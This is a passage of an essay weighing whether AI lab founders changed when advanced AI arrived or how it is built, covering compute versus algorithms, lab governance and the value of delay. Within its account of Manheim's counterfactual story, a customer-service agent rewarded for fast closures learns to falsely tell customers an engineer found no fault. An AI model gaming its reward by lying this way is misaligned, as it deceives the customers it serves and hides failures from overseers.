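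They also have a commercial interest in the argument. The three of them founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". An engineer with doubts about this work is easier to recruit if refusing makes no difference. Drago compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. (Drago is also recruiting, as a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs who wants talented people to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.)

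Drago's historical examples show that inventions don't arrive in the same order everywhere. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, although the Maya had a road more than sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These gaps lasted for centuries because few people were trying and knowledge was easily lost. AI companies read one another's papers within days, so these examples are a poor guide to how long the companies would overlook something profitable.

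Drago's better objection is that Barnett and his co-authors protect their claim from evidence. They start with technology in general, then exclude nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, and human cloning because its benefits would take decades to appear. That leaves only technology that offers a large and quick advantage. If they conclude that every technology people successfully restrain lacked such an advantage, no example could count against their claim.

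Another critic replied that a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everybody else. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. But Petrov was the only person who could make that decision, whereas Hall and Héroult were both about to solve the same problem. Most discoveries in AI are more like the aluminium process, though some choices, such as whom a lab's founders accept as an owner, are more like Petrov's.

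### How much came from compute

If most progress has come from compute, a field that started late can catch up more easily. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. (Besiroglu and Erdil worked on this study before they founded Mechanize.) They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the data are consistent with 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms helped as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while the compute that labs used grew about a millionfold. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to greater scale and the rest to algorithms. They estimated that the transformer was worth a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

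A few ideas may account for most of the progress in algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. Together, the many minor improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their curves, extended to the compute budgets of 2023, imply that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. If every tenfold saving counts equally, these two advances make up 88 percent of the gains the researchers could account for.

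This result can support either side. If two ideas produced most of the gains, the people who had them could have mattered a great deal. Researchers without large budgets might also have tried something like the transformer and dropped it, because it helps little in small models. But if the field had developed later, with plenty of cheap chips, researchers would have seen the full advantage as soon as they tried the idea, and would have gained in one step what the real field gained over several years.

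Other researchers give more of the credit to better training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that combined each year's published model designs with each year's public text collections. From 2019 to 2025, better text produced a 12-fold saving and better designs a 3.7-fold saving. Much of the work on text is collecting web pages and filtering out the bad ones, which many competent teams can do. However, the main benefit of better designs may have been to make very large models trainable at all, which the experiment couldn't detect because its models were small.

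None of these numbers is precise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, which seem to agree on a halving every six to eight months, measure three different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published rates of improvement ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It also cautions that Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to models with about 100,000 times as much compute as any they had trained.

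Compute explains most of the lead that the best recent models have over others. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold in that time, while improvements shared by all developers were worth a 7.5-fold increase. Some companies had their own methods that made small models far more efficient, but they did not get the same benefit every time, since the efficiency of one company's models could vary by a factor of 40.

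Individuals can still matter even if compute plays a large role, because someone has to decide to buy it. If chips doubled in value for money every two years, they improved about 23-fold from 2014 to 2023. The rest of the millionfold increase, a factor of more than 40,000, came from buying more chips, running them longer and designing them for AI. Amodei's insistence on building GPT-3 and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI both contributed to that part. A rich company that started late could raise its spending quickly, but chip factories take years to build.

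OpenAI's case shows how much the remaining speed-up depends on the pace of progress after a delay. Suppose that without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 would have come 18 months late. The field actually took six and a half years to get from GPT-3 to the models of late 2026. If the delayed field had covered the same ground 10 percent faster because of cheaper chips, it would reach that level 11 months late. If it had gone 10 percent slower because fewer labs were competing and investors were less excited, it would be 27 months late. Nobody knows the relative speed to within 10 percent, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's head start has shrunk or grown.

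### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train it on math or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that ended in the right answer more likely. OpenAI previewed the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version in December.

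On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and its competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*. Both companies said their models matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. The two teams used similar methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. Each team showed its model some long worked answers and then used reinforcement learning, and each model developed its own problem-solving strategies. DeepSeek also found that a model could learn to double-check its answers through reinforcement learning alone.

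Five days later, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar behaviour in a much smaller model trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). They may have started before R1 came out, although a model that small doesn't take long to train.

DeepSeek and Moonshot probably didn't copy each other. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* notes that Moonshot had been releasing reasoning models since November. But both companies knew from o1 that the approach worked, so the four months between o1's preview and R1 show only how long it took DeepSeek to follow OpenAI.

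DeepSeek may have had more help than that. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said instead in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* that DeepSeek had added new ideas to work that other people had published. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's output, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its method probably worked without it.

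The Hong Kong result is the best evidence that reasoning models would have arrived soon without OpenAI, because a university group could afford the experiment. Language models that sometimes solved hard problems already existed, and so did collections of problems with known answers. A delay of six to eighteen months seems plausible. Even if nobody had found the method, the loss would have been limited. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the method was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which takes about 1.6 years at the usual growth of 4.1-fold a year.

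The three leading labs were still close in capability in November 2026. If one shut down tomorrow, users would lose a few months of progress at most, though its past influence on the others would remain.

### Meta's expensive researchers

In 2025 Meta had plenty of chips and money but lagged behind the leading labs, so it tried to hire their researchers. According to Drago, it offered one of them a billion dollars, the researcher declined, and he accepted after Meta reportedly added another $500 million. Drago takes this as proof that very few people can advance AI.

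Such a price shows what a researcher is worth to one company, which can be far more than the person adds to the field. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on AI and a new researcher makes that spending 1 percent more productive. The researcher is worth $500 million a year to the company, or $1.5 billion over three years. If the researcher came from a rival with a similar budget and was just as useful there, the rival loses as much as the new employer gains, and AI as a whole advances no faster.

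Meta's new staff did not bring it level with the leading labs. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which that score doesn't cover. The result counts against the idea that a few star researchers can reproduce one lab's success at another, though a year and a half may be too short to rebuild a research lab, and Meta might have been further behind without the new staff.

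The labs that lost people are a better test of whether researchers can be replaced. Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI in 2025, yet OpenAI's best model still ranked second in November 2026. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, ranks 300 internal projects in a lab of 500 people that other companies constantly try to recruit from, according to the introduction to Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). When one person leaves a lab that size, colleagues can usually take over the project. In 2019 OpenAI had only a few people who both wanted to build GPT-3 and knew how, so losing one of them would have mattered more.

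### When AI does the research

AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. A lab can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, so skills that once took years to learn become much less scarce. Unfashionable ideas may benefit most. Hinton's students refused to program backpropagation, so he had to do it himself, but a lab can now have a model test an idea that none of its staff believe in.

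Some kinds of research are easier to automate than others. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast article, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has remarked that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different collections of text and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data would slow AI-driven research but not stop it from accelerating. Compute may be the tighter limit. If the most valuable ideas show their benefits only in large models, even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips, and the people who decide which experiments get them would become more important.

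AI progress could speed itself up if better AI does better research. According to Epoch AI, this depends on whether the returns to research are above 1, where a return of 1 means that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software. Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if returns are above 1, but doublings take longer and longer if returns are below it. Existing estimates range from below 1 to above it.

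Very fast progress would leave a late field little time to catch up. Suppose researchers hand most of their work to AI in 2027 and reach AGI a year later, but without the early founders the handover would happen in 2029. Even if cheaper chips let the late field do that last year of work one and a half times as fast, the work would still take eight months, and the field would make up only four months of its two-year delay.

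## Whether founders shaped how AI is built

Some people who doubt that the founders much changed when AI arrived still think they changed its character. A field that starts late may catch up on compute within a few years, but it won't necessarily end up with the same kind of companies. Chips would have become cheap without Hassabis or Altman, but their price doesn't determine whether a chief executive warns the public about human extinction or who can dismiss that executive.

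Good evidence that founders shaped how AI is built would be a group of labs that sell to the same customers, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, yet differ for years in ways that go back to their founders. It would be more convincing if the founders held their views before those views were profitable, if the labs kept to them when they became expensive, and if a lab's practice changed after a founder left.

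Comparing labs can overstate or understate their founders' influence. Some differences may just be a way to find customers. A bank or a hospital may prefer a cautious supplier, so somebody would probably have sold cautious AI even if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. Labs also copy one another. If one lab publishes a safety policy and its rivals follow, the labs end up looking alike even though the first lab's founders influenced all of them.

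### Manheim's quiet history

David Manheim, who researches AI policy and risk, wrote a story about a world in which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman; Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI; and nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously.

Without the founders, AlexNet would still have happened, but companies would have taken years longer to buy GPUs in bulk. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs would have done most of the research, and they would have applied reinforcement learning to traffic and advertising auctions instead of Go. The first large language models would have appeared in 2021 as an obscure cloud service called "Language Parroting Systems". Their makers would rarely have paid people to compare the models' answers, because that is expensive and they would have expected customers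 to deal with bad output themselves.

By 2025 the models work in back offices, and some fail badly. One telecoms company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. A hospital chain's agent writes discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding, and patients die. Nobody calls for a pause, because each failure looks like a fault in one product. Companies buy monitoring software, which vendors call "variance control".

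Then the field speeds up. In 2026 companies train models as large as GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of a hundred million, and in 2027 they spend billions on much better chips. By 2028 their progress nearly matches *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. People start to worry about controlling AI after they have handed most of their infrastructure over to it.

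In Manheim's story, models at the level of GPT-3.5 arrive about three years late, but the delay has almost disappeared by 2028. Without the labs, the final date therefore changes very little, but the world loses most of its early attention to AI's dangers. Manheim warns that this is "merely a story", not evidence. He wrote it to challenge another story, in which AI would have come later without these labs and people would have used the extra time to make it safe.

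One reader objected that the real world would have looked much more familiar. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Kurzweil was predicting when computers would overtake people. Researchers with good neural networks would therefore still have tried to master Go and build better chatbots. But the reader also expected less attention to catastrophe and less safety research, so the disagreement is mostly about timing.

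Another reader noted that the story seems to need more than one change to history. This is a serious problem, because Manheim removes the worried scientists along with the labs. He also has the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, license its technology to other firms after pressure from European regulators. The licensing makes chips plentiful in 2027 and is a large part of why the late field catches up, but it has little to do with AI's founders.

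Scientists might also have raised the alarm without the labs' help. Language models changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds, and equally capable models from Google or Microsoft might have done the same a few years later. Manheim replied that engineers can build very capable systems without seeing them as intelligent, and that clever people were still dismissing language models in 2025. He also doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models. This doubt is less convincing, since Microsoft was building record-sized language models before GPT-3.

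But a scientist's warning can have a different effect from a company's. Without these labs, Hinton might still have left Google and said that AI was dangerous, but the heads of the leading AI companies would probably have reassured the public, as most industries do when somebody calls their product dangerous.

### How the labs differ

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The table compares their labs with Meta, Musk's xAI and DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1.

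| Lab | First published framework for catastrophic risks | Its head on extinction | Weights of its best models | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Amodei signed the statement | Closed | A trust and the founders |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Altman signed the statement | Closed since GPT-3 | A nonprofit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Hassabis signed the statement | Closed | Google's parent company, Alphabet |
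| Meta | February 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg did not sign | Open up to Llama 4 in 2025 | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Musk has warned of it for years | Closed at first, some opened later | Musk |
| DeepSeek | None when R1 came out in January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public | Open | Liang |

The public warnings are the difference that comes most clearly from the founders. Legg and Altman wrote about the dangers of superhuman AI before their labs had anything to sell, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016. Zuckerberg, by contrast, called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has always dismissed it. Both sides have held roughly the same positions for about a decade. But warnings are easy to make, and they may even advertise how powerful a product is.

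Musk's company, xAI, shows that a founder's fear of AI doesn't guarantee careful practice. He has warned about AI for as long as any of the other founders, and he signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023, then announced xAI that July. When xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Musk supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made the largest developers test for catastrophic risks, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The companies would all have faced the same law, so their different positions probably owe something to the people in charge.

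Safety teams also depend on particular people. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, though it still has safety researchers. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

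Safety frameworks have spread more widely. Anthropic (2026) credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If these accounts are right, Anthropic's founders changed how their competitors and several governments handle AI, an influence that a simple comparison of labs would miss.

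However, governments were already asking for such documents. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month. Without Anthropic, companies would probably have published their frameworks somewhat later and in a different form, but few of the large American labs would have published none.

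A lab's openness seems to depend more on its market position than on its founders. OpenAI shared its research while it needed recruits and closed its models once they were valuable. Companies that are behind have more reason to give their models away, since this attracts outside developers and undercuts the leaders' prices. Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, partly because he resented Apple's control over what his apps could do. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Liang has described DeepSeek's openness as more cultural than commercial. He may mean it, since his hedge fund paid for the lab and he had no outside investors to satisfy, but the policy also suited a company trying to catch up.

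### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they asked Google to set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. Google agreed to the board but never publicly named its members. From about 2015 the founders tried to get a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

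The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended these talks after several years. Hassabis told his staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders had little to bargain with because Google already owned all the shares and paid for DeepMind's researchers and computers, and DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019. In 2014, when several buyers were interested, the founders could have refused to sell without a written guarantee of independence, but by 2021 they could only threaten to leave.

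The ban on military use didn't last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. He had more success choosing what DeepMind worked on. Google let him spend years on protein folding, which helped the company's reputation and didn't threaten its control of DeepMind.

### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board control of the company so that its mission could come before profit. On 17 November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

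Witnesses at the 2026 trial described how the board reached this decision. Sutskever, who was also a director, said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the process began partly because Sutskever had brought her his worries, according to CBS News. Former directors and executives also described Altman as resisting the board's oversight, Wang reported. Altman said there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive anyone. The board therefore acted because it distrusted Altman, not because it had evidence that a particular model was dangerous. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

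Most of OpenAI's board members had no financial stake in the company, but its employees did, and they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion. Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within five days and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* (California Insider) reports that Musk's lawyer, while questioning Altman, suggested that Altman's conditions had included a new board vetted with Nadella's approval.

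Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had the computers and the money to employ the entire staff. The founders' structure gave the directors the right to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the company running afterward.

The episode also suggests that Altman was hard to replace. Employees don't usually threaten to resign over a chief executive, and many at OpenAI believed that he had made the company's success possible. An executive with less support among investors and staff might not have been reinstated. Investors and employees sided with one founder against another, so the crisis doesn't simply show market pressure overriding a founder.

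A nonprofit foundation still governs OpenAI's business. But Bret Taylor chairs both, according to Wang, which makes it harder to imagine one overruling the other. Sutskever told the court that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's founders had watched commercial pressure change OpenAI and said they would do better, so their record is a useful test. In September 2023 they published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

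The policy did affect what the company built. Anthropic developed filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and introduced the corresponding level of safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the security requirements for this level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It said that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

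Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful lab stopped while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. This is the same problem as in the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues.

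Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
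- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions.

Neither promise covers the founders' original worry, which was a less careful rival close behind. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead in November 2026, when the three leading labs were so close together. The second promise fails if even one competitor is careless.

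An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

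Anthropic says it had not yet faced a situation in which it would have had to pause while others moved ahead. Its founders therefore kept the commitment for two and a half years without bearing its full burden, and withdrew it when they expected the burden to grow. They had also loosened an earlier, less formal restraint. After talking with Amodei, Gwern and the early investor Nishad Singh both believed, as Moskovitz did, that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its competitors'. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of rival models.

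### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have tried harder than most to keep control away from investors. The company filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two unusual shares that carry no right to profits.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly own one of two shares with special voting rights. They hold it through a holding company, and it carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. If most founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders whom Anthropic asked to protect its mission, owns the other share,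 which never expires and lets the trust elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock.

The founders' voting power is far larger than their stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company. That implies about 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders own roughly 10 percent. If they give away 80 percent of their holdings, as they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent and still have 50.1 percent of the vote. They want this voting power to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

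The founders' vote, which investors can't override, protects Anthropic's character only if the founders keep their aims, because it can protect a reckless decision as easily as a costly safety decision. The trust exists partly to deal with that problem. It chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three.

The trust has weaknesses of its own. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (In loops, 2026), published before the listing, noted that the agreement governing the trust was secret and presumably let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it. One of the trust's four board seats was empty, and the chief executive could break ties. The board has to consult the trust about changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but doesn't need its approval. According to ifeng's summary of a TechCrunch article, a board committee can also object to the trust's choice for one of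 its four seats and let Anthropic's employees decide.

The employee vote is a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI, whose directors learned what the staff thought only after acting. It also gives influence to people whose wealth depends on the share price. Amazon and Google may not need votes to influence Anthropic, because it runs its models on their computers. The trust hasn't yet publicly overruled the founders, so nobody knows whether it would succeed if it tried.

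### What survives pressure from investors and rivals

The failures at DeepMind and OpenAI and the change at Anthropic fit a general argument that founders' intentions matter little. Training a leading model costs so much that only technology giants and very large investors can pay for it. They won't spend billions on a lab that might refuse to release the result, so the lab has to behave like any other profit-seeking company. On this view, backers can replace a founder who resists by moving their money and computers to a lab that will seek profit, and the researchers may follow.

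Amodei has acknowledged part of this problem. When Anthropic considered taking money from Gulf states in 2025, he wrote to employees that the prospect of future investment could give such backers "soft power". He proposed taking the money without agreeing to conditions and refusing any that investors asked for later. DeepMind's founders had hoped for something similar when they chose Google.

The argument is strongest for practices that make a lab slower than its rivals. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models, Anthropic stopped waiting for others to release theirs first, and no leading lab now promises to pause alone. Independent control has also done badly, because investors and owners resist it even when it doesn't slow the lab down. DeepMind never got it, and OpenAI's board lost much of its authority the first time it used that authority against Altman.

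It is weaker for practices that cost little or help to sell a product. The heads of the three leading labs still warn that AI could be catastrophic, and all three labs still employ teams to study how it might go wrong. A lab can do both without losing customers, and reliable models are easier to sell. Laws in California, New York and Europe now require some of what Anthropic began voluntarily, so part of its founders' influence no longer depends on their goodwill, though these laws also make the labs more alike.

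A few differences between labs have survived even when they hurt the company. In February 2026, within days of dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A company that cared only about profit might have given way, though refusing may also have won Anthropic customers and recruits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day and said that it included similar limits. If those limits are as strict in practice as the ones Anthropic wanted, the two labs differed mainly in how they negotiated. If they are looser, Anthropic's founders made a difference, but one that OpenAI was ready to undo.

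## What an earlier date or a different character is worth in the long run

Suppose OpenAI brought AI forward by 18 months, which is the best single guess for its effect on language models, and that none of this head start has faded. Those 18 months could decide whether someone who is dying now survives, but they matter very little over a future of a million years unless the earlier date also changes how safe AI is or who controls it.

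### What a year means to people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If AGI could soon prevent nearly all of those deaths, having it 18 months earlier would save up to 93 million people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a case for speed on this kind of reasoning. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If AI kills everyone with probability *x*, building it at once gives people more years than never building it as long as:

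(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. The more realistic choice is when to build it, and waiting makes sense while safety research is reducing the risk quickly. In most of the cases Bostrom works through, the best delay is less than ten years.

About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay therefore benefits people alive today only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.8 percentage points or more. (His own threshold is about three times as high, because he assumes that 2.5 percent die each year.)

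In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Mechanize co-founder Barnett (2026) weighs delay against extinction risk in the same way. He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. He says a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths, though 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 620 million.

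Concern for people alive today doesn't always favour speed. Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for accelerating it "abhorrent". Bostrom also leaves future generations out of his calculation, but he wrote in a forum discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered.

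### Ord's curve of value over time

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord accounts for future generations by drawing a curve, *v*(*t*), of how good the world is in each year *t* from now until humanity ends at time *T*. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Ord counts a good year in the distant future as much as a good year now.

An advancement moves the whole curve earlier by *A* years. People skip the next *A* years at today's level and reach every later stage sooner. If the end date is fixed, they also get *A* extra years at the final level:

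gain ≈ *A* × (*v*(*T*) − *v*(0))

When life at the end is far better than life today, this is close to *A* × *v*(*T*). But if the end moves earlier by *A* years too, the extra years at the end disappear and only the skipped years remain:

gain ≈ −*A* × *v*(0)

Suppose a year of today's world is worth 1 unit, the future lasts 1,000 years, and value rises steadily to 10 units a year. The whole future is then worth 5,500 units. If an advancement of two years doesn't change the end date, people lose two years worth 1 unit each and gain two worth 10 each, for a net gain of 18 units, or 0.3 percent of the total. If the end also comes two years sooner, they lose 2 units.

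Humanity might end at a fixed time, for example when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits. The end might instead come sooner if progress speeds up, because some technology could destroy humanity soon after somebody invents it, and AGI could be such a technology. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

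Nobody knows which kind of end humanity faces. If the end is fixed with probability *p*, the expected gain is:

*A* × (*p* × *v*(*T*) − *v*(0))

If the final years are ten times as good as today's, an advancement is worth having on average when *p* is above 10 percent. So Ord's argument doesn't show that faster progress is bad, and he says he isn't claiming it is.

Neither formula includes the length of the future. If the future in the example lasted 10,000 years instead of 1,000, it would be worth 55,000 units, but the two-year advancement would still gain only 18. A short head start therefore adds a smaller share of the total value the longer humanity lasts. The exception is when value grows exponentially right up to the end, because an advancement then raises the value of every future year by the same percentage. Ord calls such growth unlikely over the very long run, according to a summary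 of his chapter in *Summary thread Essays on Longtermism chapters*.

A permanent increase in the pace of progress would be another exception, because its effect grows with time. AI may well cause such an increase, but if somebody else would have built the same AI two years later, its founders have only brought it forward by two years. Ord makes the same point about farming, which people began independently in at least five parts of the world.

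### Why Bostrom put safety ahead of speed

Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than developing technology sooner. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support enormous numbers of people, so every year of delay wastes a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their energy for a billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years.

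The conclusion holds for much shorter futures. Ord calculates that if humanity could survive for a million years, mostly at a high and steady level, bringing progress forward by one year is worth about as much as improving the chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million. He thinks improving that chance would be much easier. OpenAI's 18 months would then be worth 1.5 parts in a million. If founding OpenAI raised the risk of extinction by even one part in 100,000, the harm was more than six times the benefit.

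To be worthwhile, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for people alive today, but by only 0.0001 points for the million-year future. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether its founders did harm, because they give different weight to people not yet born.

Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument applies better to asteroids than to AI. An asteroid would leave a dead planet, but an AI that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation and spread through space, so the long future would not be empty. One commenter replied that he would still care whether the lives in that future were good or horrible. Barnett's objection holds only if an AI civilisation would be nearly as good as a human one. He argues that machines could be conscious, which supports his case, but conscious machines could still create a terrible world.

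Barnett also argues that people can't predict effects over billions of years, and that anyone who wants to delay AI must show that the delay would put the world on a lastingly better path. That demand is fair, and it also applies to claims about character, because a founder's careful habits don't matter in the long run if everybody abandons them within ten years.

### A model released early and a norm that others inherit

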